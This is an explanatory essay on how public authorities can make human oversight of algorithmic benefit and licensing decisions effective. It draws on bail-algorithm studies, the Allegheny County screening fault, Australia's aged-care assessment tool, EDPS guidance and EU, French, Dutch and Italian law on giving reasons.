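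A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them get into trouble. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it using the fact that defendants were assigned to stricter or more lenient judges more or less by chance.

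They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done at least as well by tossing a coin, like the official in the last row of the table.

The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so nobody could have identified them by their override rates. They differed from the others in using information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became stricter with low-risk defendants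 after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial in which judges saw the recommendations of a similar tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in only some cases. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on the judges' decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) later used the trial to compare judges with the tool, judges without it, and the tool alone. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges followed the tool 70 per cent of the time but made no fewer errors with it. The tool alone made more errors than the judges and was unnecessarily harsh. Always following it would therefore have made decisions in Dane County worse, whereas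 most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better to follow their tool more often.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that studies of judges do not suggest over-reliance on software. In a Virginia study they discuss, the influence of the recommendations even declined over time. But this is only slightly reassuring for a benefits office, because judges are used to disagreeing with their advisers, and few officials who process 1,000 recommendations a month are as independent.

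Even judges respond to incentives. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more frequent in marginal cases. Her results are consistent with the idea that judges face less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended the decision. An official worried about blame might therefore follow a recommendation without believing it is right, and training in how the software works would not change this.

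### The call screeners who noticed

The best evidence that staff can catch errors in their daily work comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there take reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. From 2016, software showed them a risk score between 1 and 20. The fault caused it to miscalculate some scores, so screeners unknowingly worked with wrong ones.

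In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This was true even where screeners needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the score, as the signing official in the invented office also does.

The screeners had several advantages over that official and over the caseworkers in Los Angeles. They had spoken to the person making the report and could look up the family's history in the county's records. The fault affected how the software processed the data, not the records the screeners read, so they could judge a case independently of the mistake. Their job had also existed before the software. An important limit of the study is that it measured only whether screeners departed from miscalculated scores,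 and even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child.

### When people catch errors, and what nobody has measured

The best-supported condition for catching errors is access to information that does not come from the recommendation. The screeners had such information, the law students had the original court files, and the best bail judges used facts that the algorithm lacked. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memory, and they gave up correct answers even on easy questions. These comparisons are between studies with different people and tasks, so they suggest a cause but do not prove it.

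Most of the bail judges had the same opportunities as the best ones and used them badly, so information alone is not enough. People also need to know which facts matter and to find out when they were wrong. Benefits officials who wrongly stop a payment may hear about it only if the claimant complains, and they may never hear about one they wrongly continue. An official could therefore make the same mistake for years and assume the decisions were right because nobody objected.

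Officials probably need enough time too, as the Los Angeles court audit suggests. But none of these experiments gave some officials four minutes and others 40 for the same cases, so they cannot show how much time is enough. The time needed will also depend on the error.

There is almost no evidence on how often officials catch errors in everyday administrative work. Allegheny County is an exception only because its software malfunctioned in a way that researchers could reconstruct. An office can measure its own catch rate, but the Polish, Catalan and Spanish figures cover only how often staff disagreed with the system. Long-term evidence is also scarce. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, in which use tended to decline. That decline does not show how well people check the suggestions they still use after a year.

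Errors may also be much rarer in an office than in an experiment. In the Los Angeles experiment, the worst chatbots gave 12 to 21 wrong answers out of 45. If only 20 of the invented office's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the official will approve an average of 49 correct ones before reaching an error. The experiments do not show whether someone would still read the fiftieth file carefully.

None of these studies tested officials who receive a finished letter with an outcome, reasons and a citation of the statute, which language models have made easy to produce. The Colorado officials edited questions, and the law students ticked boxes about single requirements. A complete letter gives an official more to check, and its mistakes are more likely to be close to correct. Ben Green, who surveyed government policies on human oversight, concluded from earlier evidence that people are unable to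 perform the oversight those policies expect of them. The Allegheny screeners show that this is not always true, but an authority that relies on officials to catch errors in complete letters has no comparable evidence that they can.

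## Organising the official's work and measuring whether it has effect

An authority decides most of what helps or hinders an official in catching errors: what the official may change, what the screen shows, how long a case may take, and how much work it is to disagree with the system. The authority also has to find out whether the oversight works, and it cannot tell that from signatures or override rates.

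The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, discusses both how to organise the official's work and how to measure its effect in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Officials need a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they are trying to prevent harm.

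Managers can create or destroy the last condition, although it sounds like a matter of character. The EDPS gives the example of Australia's Robodebt scheme, where staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices. Many processed them without a proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices, not their accuracy.

### Power to depart from the output

The legal tests require officials to have real authority to reject a recommendation, so a rejection should not count against them, even if the software turns out to be right. The EDPS reports that some local managers in the Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited changes to the software's results because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

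In May 2026 the EDPS followed the paper with a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It suggests that the official's task description should state the power to override, and that officials should be able to halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a systemic fault. An official in the invented benefits office who finds the wrong person's salary in three claimants' files in one morning could then hold back the entire month's recommendations, because correcting only those three would leave any similar mistakes in the other 997 files.

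The case against this power is that officials may use it inconsistently. Two people with the same needs could receive different amounts, and a limited budget might run out. Australia chose consistency when it introduced its Support at Home programme in November 2025. An assessor interviews an older person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. *Aged care single assessment system*, by the national audit office (ANAO), describes the part of the tool that sets the funding level as a rules-based algorithm. The eight levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level can change a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

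Liao explains in an article for families that early guidance promised assessors an override, but the government removed it before the tool went live. An official still formally makes the decision. In emails from October 2025, published in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), staff wrote that "assessment delegates" decide the funding level but must follow the method that the rules prescribe. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that Senator David Pocock asked the department what purpose the assessors served, and the inquiry heard that they were there to run the algorithm.

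The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that his investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. The department cited 22,000 trials and more than 200,000 assessments in its defence. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

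Nobody has therefore shown that assessors would make fewer mistakes than the algorithm, and overriding it could make results worse, as it did with the bail judges. But assessors meet the person and may learn something the questionnaire doesn't cover. Without an override, they can do little with that knowledge except change the answers they enter. The department has since let assessors reopen and amend completed assessments, which experts quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* call a workaround. Editing helps if an answer was wrong. If the answers were right and the result still makes no sense, it tempts assessors to enter false ones, and the department loses the evidence that its algorithm needs correcting.

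The arrangement also makes it easy to blame the wrong person. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* describes how the department blamed assessors for inappropriate results that they were not allowed to correct.

The government prefers to let assessors refer difficult cases upwards, and it expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. Central review may keep decisions more consistent than thousands of separate overrides, but it takes longer. The Ombudsman doubted that referring wrong results to the department would be enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. One family complained to him that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months, Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports. In June, HelloCare (2026)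 reported on an opposition bill to restore the override. In November, a Senate committee was still urging the government to change the law, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

Disability funding could produce the same dispute. According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the National Disability Insurance Scheme is moving towards tools that generate a person's budget from a needs assessment. In 2023 the responsible minister, Bill Shorten, promised that automation would not replace manual approval or prevent changes. Staff could then modify a computer-generated support package that did not fit someone's needs, according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*. Disabled people can test any new tool against his promise by checking whether the person who approves the budget can still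 change it.

An office can detect a lack of real authority by comparing teams that handle similar cases. If officials under one manager never reject a recommendation while those under another reject 8 per cent, the difference is more likely to be due to the managers than to the claimants. Frequent changes to the data just before a decision are another sign, because officials may be changing the input to get the result they want.

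### The file and the reason for the flag

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials had authority but not the information to use it. From 2013, the tax administration used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

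An official in this position knows only that something is supposed to be wrong. A missing signature or late invoice that might mean nothing in another file can look like evidence of fraud. If the screen had shown that the applicant's nationality raised the score, the official could have seen that this was no evidence against the family. Managers might also have noticed much sooner that the model was discriminating.

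Better information would not have prevented all the harm, because an official who fully understood the score would still have applied the tax administration's repayment rule. Under that rule, people had to repay a whole year's benefit for small mistakes, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

For each recommendation, the benefits office should show the official the facts the software relied on, where each came from, and how old it is. The official also needs the original documents and a way to contact the claimant. For the claimant with a namesake, the most useful item might be the date of birth attached to the salary in the tax register. With a learned model, the screen should also show which features raised the score most. These are only clues to how the model works and do not establish that the claimant did anything wrong.

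Explaining a recommendation can sometimes lead to worse decisions. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. A short paragraph on why a claimant "appears to have undeclared income" could have the same effect on a benefits official. A link to the payslip is safer because the official can check the payslip directly.

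The office's computer logs can show how often officials sign a decision without opening any document except the recommendation. An official who opens nothing else has not considered the file, though opening a document does not prove that the official read it. The office can also ask officials, a day later, which fact decided a particular case. If they can only repeat the risk score, they either did not have other information about the case or did not use it.

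### Enough time

The single official would have nine minutes per file only by spending all 150 hours a month on files, with no time for training, meetings or questions from colleagues.

The office should start by working out how much time a case needs. Suppose a trial shows that an official needs five minutes to check the claimant's identity and income in the registers, ten to read the file, five to contact the claimant or read her reply, and five to record the decision. At 25 minutes per file, a thousand files a month take about 417 hours. If each official has 150 hours a month for this work, the office needs about 2.8 officials. With only one, it can handle 360 files properly, and the backlog grows by 640 every month unless the office reduces the number of recommendations it acts on.

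Managers must not treat the average time as a limit for each case. If 800 files take 15 minutes each and 200 take 65, the average is also 25 minutes. Allowing 25 minutes for every file would give the official too much time for most of them and far too little for the hardest. The official must also be able to keep a case open while waiting for evidence. A claimant may need two weeks to obtain a letter from her employer, which takes almost none of the official's time but will cause trouble if every case has to be closed within the week.

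In its checklist, the EDPS proposes a maximum workload per shift and recommends that officials do no other work while checking decisions. A maximum protects them from the kind of production target that damaged Robodebt, but it costs money. The authority should find out whether this cost cancels out the saving from the software before it introduces the system, while it can still decide to automate only the cases in which the law leaves no room for judgement.

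Rushed reviews often show up in the distribution of review times. If the median file takes 25 minutes but officials approve 200 files in the last two hours of every month, the median will not show the problem. Very short times are more informative than long ones, since a file may stay open for 40 minutes while the official is at lunch.

### Training for the errors that occur

Officials need to know the benefits statute and how the software typically goes wrong. In the invented office, they need to learn that the register sometimes mixes up people with the same name and may record a loan as income, and that the software cannot recognise hardship.

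The EDPS recommends showing officials real cases of failure during training, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. It also says training should cover whether wrongly acting or wrongly failing to act is worse. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. They reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure how to use them in their decisions.

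Training becomes outdated when the software changes. A new version may stop confusing people who share a name but begin to misread a redesigned payslip, and officials trained on the old version will look for the wrong mistake. The EDPS therefore advises authorities to reconsider their oversight arrangements with every update. It also suggests periodically testing how well officials decide without the system, because people who mostly approve recommendations may lose the skill they need to judge them.

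To see whether training worked, the office can ask several officials to decide the same past case. Large differences between their decisions suggest that they understand the law differently, although some disagreement is legitimate when the law contains a hardship clause. Training cannot make up for the absence of the other conditions. An official who knows how to find a namesake error still needs the date of birth, the time to check it and permission to act on the result.

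### Forming a view before seeing the recommendation

An official who has seen a recommendation to stop a benefit may read the file looking for reasons to stop it. One remedy is to hide the recommendation until the official has recorded a provisional decision. According to the EDPS, some radiologists who work with AI already judge an image before they see the software's assessment. The EDPS suggests the same order for other non-urgent work, partly because the office can then see how often people change their minds after seeing the recommendation.

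Hiding the software's recommendation from the official is hard in the benefits office. The official receives only cases in which the software recommends stopping the benefit, so the arrival of a file shows what the software recommended. The office would have to mix in files that the software did not select. Reviewing 100 of these a month would take about 42 hours, at 25 minutes each, and would also reveal some overpayments that the software had missed.

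Hiding all the software's output from the official would also hide its most useful results, such as one relevant payment found in 60 pages of bank statements. The office could show the official such evidence first and the recommendation later. The order in which the software presents the evidence might still influence the official, but the official can check the evidence against the documents.

If the office cannot do even this for every file, it could do it for a random tenth. It should record the provisional decision, the final one and, after a later check, which was right. If officials mostly abandon correct decisions to follow wrong recommendations, the software is making their decisions worse. If the recommendations mostly correct officials' mistakes, hiding them for longer would achieve little.

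A second official also helps only if they judge independently. The EDPS's checklist suggests that more than one person should independently examine high-stakes decisions, such as the withdrawal of funds. The benefits office would then need about 5.6 officials instead of 2.8. If the second official sees the first one's signature, they may defer to it just as the first deferred to the software. Working in parallel avoids this, but the office then needs a rule for cases where the two disagree.

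### The same effort for agreeing and disagreeing

Software can make one answer easier than the other without prohibiting either. The British Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends what immigration officials should do next in a case. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC is "not an automated decision-making tool", that staff can accept or reject each recommendation, and that they have no targets for either.

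The campaign group Privacy International obtained the tool's manuals and training guide and attached them to its August 2025 complaint to the data protection regulator, *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025). The training materials require officials to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, according to PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms*. Privacy International points out that officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Lawyers for some of the migrants told the group that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons.

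The Home Office's statement and the campaigners' criticism can both be true, because an office may have no target for acceptances and still expect its staff to complete a certain number of cases. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a written paragraph, a busy official has a reason to accept that is unrelated to the migrant's case. Nobody has published how often officials catch IPIC's wrong recommendations, so this design does not prove that they approve them.

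The office needs officials to explain their decisions both when they reject the software's recommendation and when they accept it. When officials explain rejections, managers can see where someone departs from the usual practice, and the explanations can reveal faults in the software. Acceptances need explaining too, since that is where the undetected errors are. In both cases, the office can ask one short question about which document or statement supports the outcome. If each answer takes two minutes, 1,000 answers a month take about 33 hours, which the office has to include in its time budget.

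A free-text box is not enough if officials can fill it with a stock phrase or have a language model write the text. Asking them for a specific document makes this harder and lets an auditor check whether the document supports the decision. The office should also compare how many clicks and minutes each answer takes, and look for the same sentence in hundreds of files.

### What the AI Act, Canada and the EDPS require

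The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. The Act covers learned models, but generally not software that only applies rules written by people. Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

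Article 26 requires the authority that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Levitina objects that the Act does too little about the quality of oversight and about how overseers fit into the organisation. For example, it sets no minimum time per case. The duties for benefits systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment the EU approved in June postponed them to 2 December 2027.

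Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess a system's likely impact and assign it to one of four levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse. Training requirements also become stricter as the level rises.

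The directive spares a department from paying people to sign minor decisions, but which decisions count as minor depends heavily on the assessment. A benefits office might regard the effect of a stopped payment as moderate and reversible because it can pay the arrears later, but a claimant who loses her flat in the meantime suffers serious harm that the arrears won't undo.

The EDPS's 2025 paper imposes no legal duties and expressly offers no legal interpretation. Its most demanding advice is that where officials rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an authority should treat the system as if it made the decisions itself, and organise its safeguards accordingly. The 2026 checklist is likewise meant for self-assessment, not as a test of compliance. It is written for EU institutions, but the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful for other organisations that have to turn the AI Act's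 general duties into a working process.

The EDPS also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is not ready for use. An authority that finds many errors should therefore fix the software before hiring more people to check the results.

### Counting errors instead of overrides

Suppose two offices receive the same 1,000 monthly recommendations to stop a benefit, 80 of which are wrong. Office A changes 20 recommendations, 12 of which were wrong. Office B changes 100, 60 of which were wrong.

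| | Nobody checks | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations changed | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 0 | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 80 | 68 | 20 |
| Correct recommendations changed (new errors) | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Errors left | 80 | 76 | 60 |
| Override rate | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 15% | 75% |

Office A's low override rate makes its software seem reliable and its officials steady, while Office B's high rate may make it look so erratic that a manager tells staff to disagree with the software less often. If the developers later improve the software, Office B's override rate should fall even though its officials are working as carefully as before. A high or low target for overrides would therefore reward the wrong behaviour.

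The catch rate also leaves out the new errors an office makes by changing correct recommendations. Office B catches five times as many errors as Office A, but it also makes five times as many new ones, so the total falls only from 76 to 60. Whether that matters depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An office that approves a wrong recommendation takes a benefit away from someone who is entitled to it, whereas an office that changes a correct one keeps paying someone who is not entitled and may be able to recover the money later.

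If a wrongful stop does five times as much harm as a wrongful payment, Office A's errors cause 348 units of harm (68 × 5 + 8) and Office B's cause 140 (20 × 5 + 40). Without any checking, the harm would be 400 units. Office A's official has therefore prevented 13 per cent of the harm, and Office B's staff 65 per cent.

Both offices are right in 60 per cent of the cases they change. Ten changes therefore prevent six wrongful stops and cause four wrongful payments, which is worthwhile if a wrongful stop does more than two-thirds as much harm as a wrongful payment. Most benefits easily meet this condition, but gun licences may not. An official who wrongly grants a licence that the software recommended refusing could cause a death, whereas a wrongful refusal usually deprives someone of a hobby. With the same figures, Office B would then be more dangerous than Office A.

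The comparison can also help to justify the staff. If Office A has one official and Office B has 2.8, the additional 1.8 officials prevent 48 wrongful stops a month, or about 27 each, but also allow 32 more wrongful payments. A finance ministry can use these figures to judge whether the additional officials are worth their salaries.

In practice, the office would not know that 80 recommendations are wrong, so experienced officials have to decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The EDPS gives a sample of 10 per cent as an example and wants the sample to include different outcomes. At 1,000 files a month, such a sample would contain about eight wrong recommendations, so the office would need five months to collect 40. Successful complaints are a poor substitute for this review, because many people who wrongly lose a benefit never complain.

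Sampling also comes too late for the people in the sample. The office must restore their payments when it finds a mistake, and look for the same mistake in files it did not sample.

### Testing with mock files

An office can measure its catch rate faster by planting errors in invented cases. Airports do something similar, called Threat Image Projection. As the EDPS describes it, the software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they spotted the weapon, which also keeps them attentive when real threats are rare.

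The benefits office could create a fictional claimant whose file contains someone else's salary and a recommendation to stop her benefit. The file should look like any other and arrive in the normal queue. The computer system must treat it as a test, so that no letter goes out, no payment changes and the claimant is not counted in the statistics. Staff should know that the office runs such tests, but not which files are mock ones. If they can identify a mock file, they may take unusual care with it, and the office will learn little about how they handle real ones.

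Some mock files must contain correct recommendations, because otherwise an official who rejected everything would get a perfect score. These files also show how often officials introduce new errors, which the office needs to know to calculate harm. Absurd errors would inflate the catch rate, so the planted errors should resemble those the office finds in its samples: confused namesakes, outdated incomes, loans recorded as wages, unrecognised hardship, and fluent draft letters that cite the wrong paragraph.

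Suppose officials catch 10 of 40 planted errors. That is a catch rate of 25 per cent, but with so few errors, luck plays a large part. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 14 to 40 per cent. If the office repeated the test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The interval here excludes Office B's 75 per cent but includes Office A's 15 per cent, so the office cannot be confident that it is doing better than Office A.

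To narrow the margin of error to about five percentage points either way, the office would need around 290 planted errors, or 24 a month for a year. At 25 minutes per file, officials would spend ten hours a month on these files, and twice that if the office added an equal number of correct mock files. The formula assumes that each planted error is an independent trial. If one official receives most of them, or if nearly all involve namesakes, the result is a less reliable measure of the whole office than the sample size implies.

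An office can also use mock files to compare working conditions, which few published experiments have done with officials. It could randomly assign officials to see the recommendation either immediately or only after making a provisional decision. If the first group caught 10 of 40 errors and the second caught 20 of 40, showing the recommendation later would probably be better, but the true improvement could be anywhere from under five to over 40 percentage points. The office should repeat the test before rebuilding its software around the result.

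Ranking staff by their results, as managers will be tempted to do, would mostly reflect luck, because each person receives only a handful of planted errors. Officials who fear the ranking may also start to reject anything unusual. The EDPS recommends analysing the causes of failures instead of looking for scapegoats. If nearly everyone misses the planted error involving a namesake, for example, the screen probably does not show the date of birth.

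The office should decide before the test what catch rate it will accept. With 80 wrong recommendations a month, a catch rate of 14 to 40 per cent means that 48 to 69 claimants a month wrongly lose their benefit through decisions an official has signed.

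## Giving reasons, and testing them on review and appeal

When an official approves a wrong recommendation, the claimant is often the next person who could notice the mistake. She knows where she works and what she earns, but this helps only if the office tells her which facts it relied on. If the decision letter gives no reasons, she can complain that the decision is unfair, but she can't point out that it was based on someone else's salary.

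### What reasons have to do

Reasons should show that the authority considered the relevant matters and used its power properly, and they should give the person something specific to dispute. The Council of Europe therefore wants the authority to explain the system's purpose, the parameters considered and the logic behind the outcome, and does not accept a generic explanation. If people cannot fully understand how the system works, the authority should say so.

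Suppose a statute ends a benefit when income exceeds €1,500 a month for three months, but lets the office continue payment in cases of special hardship. A claimant has started work at a bakery and is behind with her rent. The first two columns of this table show two letters the office might send her, one with empty reasons and one with adequate reasons.

| Empty letter | Adequate letter | Difference |
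|---|---|---|
| "You are no longer entitled to your benefit." | "Your benefit will end on 1 November. Section 12 of the Benefits Act ends it when income exceeds €1,500 a month for three months." | She can look up the rule. |
| "Our records show a change in your circumstances." | "The tax register shows a salary of €1,900 from Harbour Bakery in each of July, August and September." | She can compare the figures with her payslips. |
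| "We use modern technology to treat everyone fairly." | "Software compared your income with the limit and recommended ending your benefit. If your income had been €1,500 or less in any of these months, it would not have done so. It does not assess hardship." | She learns what the software did and what would have changed its output. |
| "We took all relevant circumstances into account." | "You wrote that you owe two months' rent. I considered continuing your benefit because of hardship. I decided not to, because your landlord accepts instalments of €100 a month and your salary covers them." | She can see how the official answered her argument, and reply to it. |
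| "Please see our website for more information." | "You can ask for a review by another official until 30 November. We will send you your file if you ask for it." | She knows what to do next, and by when. |

The office could send the empty letter unchanged to all 1,000 claimants. In the adequate letter, the employer's name may be the most useful detail. A claimant who has never worked at Harbour Bakery will see at once that the office has confused her with someone else. The official may still have underestimated a claimant's hardship and made the wrong decision, but a reviewer can see how the official assessed it. The office's software can fill in the rule, the figures and the deadline, so only the paragraph on hardship needs much of the official's time.

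### How much an authority must disclose

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The Vienna court that heard her case said this information even suggested that her credit was good.

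The European court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, as the adequate letter does. If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

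Such "what if" explanations work well for an income limit, but less well for a model with hundreds of features. Many changes might have lowered a claimant's score, and the office could mention her income and leave out her street. The ruling also covers only decisions under Article 22(1) of the GDPR. If an official takes a meaningful part in the decision, the claimant has to rely on other law, mainly the administrative duty to give reasons.

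French law lists what an authority must disclose, and the list also covers partly automated decisions. Under Article L. 311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration, an individual decision based on algorithmic processing must include a notice that says so. The French government's guide, data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite*, offers a model notice that states the purpose of the processing and links to its rules. If the person asks for more, Article R. 311-3-1-2, which stands in the Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), requires the authority to disclose in intelligible form, unless the law protects them as secrets:

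- how far, and in what way, the processing contributed to the decision;
- the data it used and their sources;
- the parameters and any weights, as applied to this person's situation;
- the operations it performed.

In practice, this has helped few people. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) covers 163 French rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 that dealt with Article L. 311-3-1. All but two concerned social benefits, and one lawyer represented the claimant in 90 per cent of them. Most claimants were contesting demands to repay benefits and suspected that an algorithm had selected them for a check. Only one court annulled a decision because the notice was missing.

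The other courts mostly reasoned that the decision did not rest on the algorithm, because the algorithm had only chosen whom to check and an official had then established the overpayment. In five cases, the court criticised the claimant for not proving that an algorithm had played a part, although the missing notice was meant to tell them this. Claimants did better under ordinary administrative law. More than 60 won at least partly on other grounds, according to the list of rulings that Ducros and colleagues published.

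An official's signature also weakens the penalty for leaving out the notice. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without the notice has been void, as Etalab's *Webinaire algorithmes* (2020) explained to French authorities. The statute contains no such express penalty for partly automated decisions.

In 2017 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled that authorities must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the AERIUS software fully, in good time and without being asked. AERIUS calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on protected nature areas, and authorities relied on its results when they granted permits to livestock farms. Without this information, people who wanted to challenge a permit could not check how the authority had reached its decision, and would be at a disadvantage in court.

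The words "in good time" matter because if a claimant has 30 days to challenge a decision and the office takes 40 days to send her the parameters, she has to decide whether to sue before she knows what went wrong. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* reports that the reasons for a Dutch automated decision must now explain the role of the algorithm, the choices about input data, and how the data led to the outcome.

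Italy's Council of State reached similar conclusions in 2019, when teachers challenged the software that had assigned them to schools. Some had received posts far from home, while colleagues ranked below them got the places they wanted. In April the court held that the authority must disclose who designed the algorithm, how it reaches decisions, and which priorities and data it uses. The authority must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that the public and the judge can understand it. In further rulings that December, the court held that the software's makers could not invoke trade secrecy and that a person must be able to check and overrule the automated result.

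Whether people also need the source code depends on what they want to prove. In September 2025, Ferrari Zumbini reports, Spain's Supreme Court gave Civio, a non-profit organisation, access to the code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for the social bonus, a subsidy. An organisation with programmers can use such code to check whether the software applies the law correctly. The code would be little use to a claimant with a namesake, who needs to see the entry in the tax register.

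### Reasons drafted by a language model

A language model could write the adequate letter in seconds, taking the bakery's name from the register, summarising the claimant's message about her rent and explaining why her hardship is not special. Such detail used to be some evidence that an official had read the file, because someone had to read it to write the letter. Now an official could send the letter without reading either it or the file.

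An office can see the problem by asking the model to justify the opposite outcome from the same file. If both letters are convincing, the quality of the letter it sent is no evidence that anyone chose between the outcomes. The Council of Europe says authorities should tell people when they use chatbots to explain a decision. Disclosure is fair, but it does not show whether an official considered the case.

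A record the official makes before the model drafts anything is better evidence. The official could write a short note of the outcome, the facts that decided it and the strongest point in the claimant's favour. The computer should timestamp the note and lock it against later changes. The office should also keep the instructions to the model, its first draft and the official's edits. If the letter relies on the landlord's agreement to accept instalments but the note does not mention it, the model may have added a reason that played no part in the official's decision.

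An official could have another chatbot write the note, so a reviewer should compare it with the log of opened documents and any record of a conversation with the claimant. None of these records is conclusive alone, but faking all of them consistently is harder than signing a fluent letter. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 requires authorities to make their use of AI traceable, which Ferrari Zumbini takes to imply a record of how the algorithm reached its conclusion. The office also needs a record of the official's work to show that the official took part.

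Language models also make it easier to invent reasons after someone has sued. Ferrari Zumbini reports that English law, and to some extent American law, lets authorities add reasons during litigation, while an Italian court would still annul a decision issued without them. The English approach avoids repeating a procedure that reached the right outcome, but it was safer when officials needed some effort to reconstruct the reasons. A court that accepts late reasons should now ask for evidence that the authority had them when it made the decision.

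### A refused bonus and a refused licence

In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli compares how different legal systems would handle two invented cases, one fully and one partly automated. In the first, Mrs Ratatouille, a restaurant owner, applies through a government website for a bonus to offset losses during the Covid pandemic. She sees a page stating that she is not eligible, with no reasons given, and she cannot correct or resubmit her application on the website.

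In the second, Ms Tramp applies to a local authority for a licence to sell newspapers and maps at a kiosk. An AI program assesses such things as traffic, population density and her finances, and produces a negative opinion. Relying entirely on that opinion, the authority refuses the licence as "contrary to the public interest". It will not disclose how the program works.

Mrs Ratatouille must first show that a web page can be a decision. The same question arose in a real case in Amsterdam, where an online form denied someone Covid support. The authority at first argued that it had made no decision, but the district court disagreed. After that, her case is fairly simple, because almost all the legal systems entitle her to reasons, and few of them distinguish between fixed rules and a learned model. The United Kingdom has no absolute duty to give reasons, but fairness may still require them.

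Ms Tramp clearly has a decision to challenge, because an official made it. But the authority can say that the official exercised judgement and happened to agree with the program. To prove otherwise, she needs information about the program, and the legal systems differ most on access to it. According to Conticelli, Austrian law would require a clear account of the factors behind the refusal, but not necessarily the source code. Italian courts put transparency before commercial confidentiality. In the United States, the interests of private developers generally prevail, with narrow exceptions.

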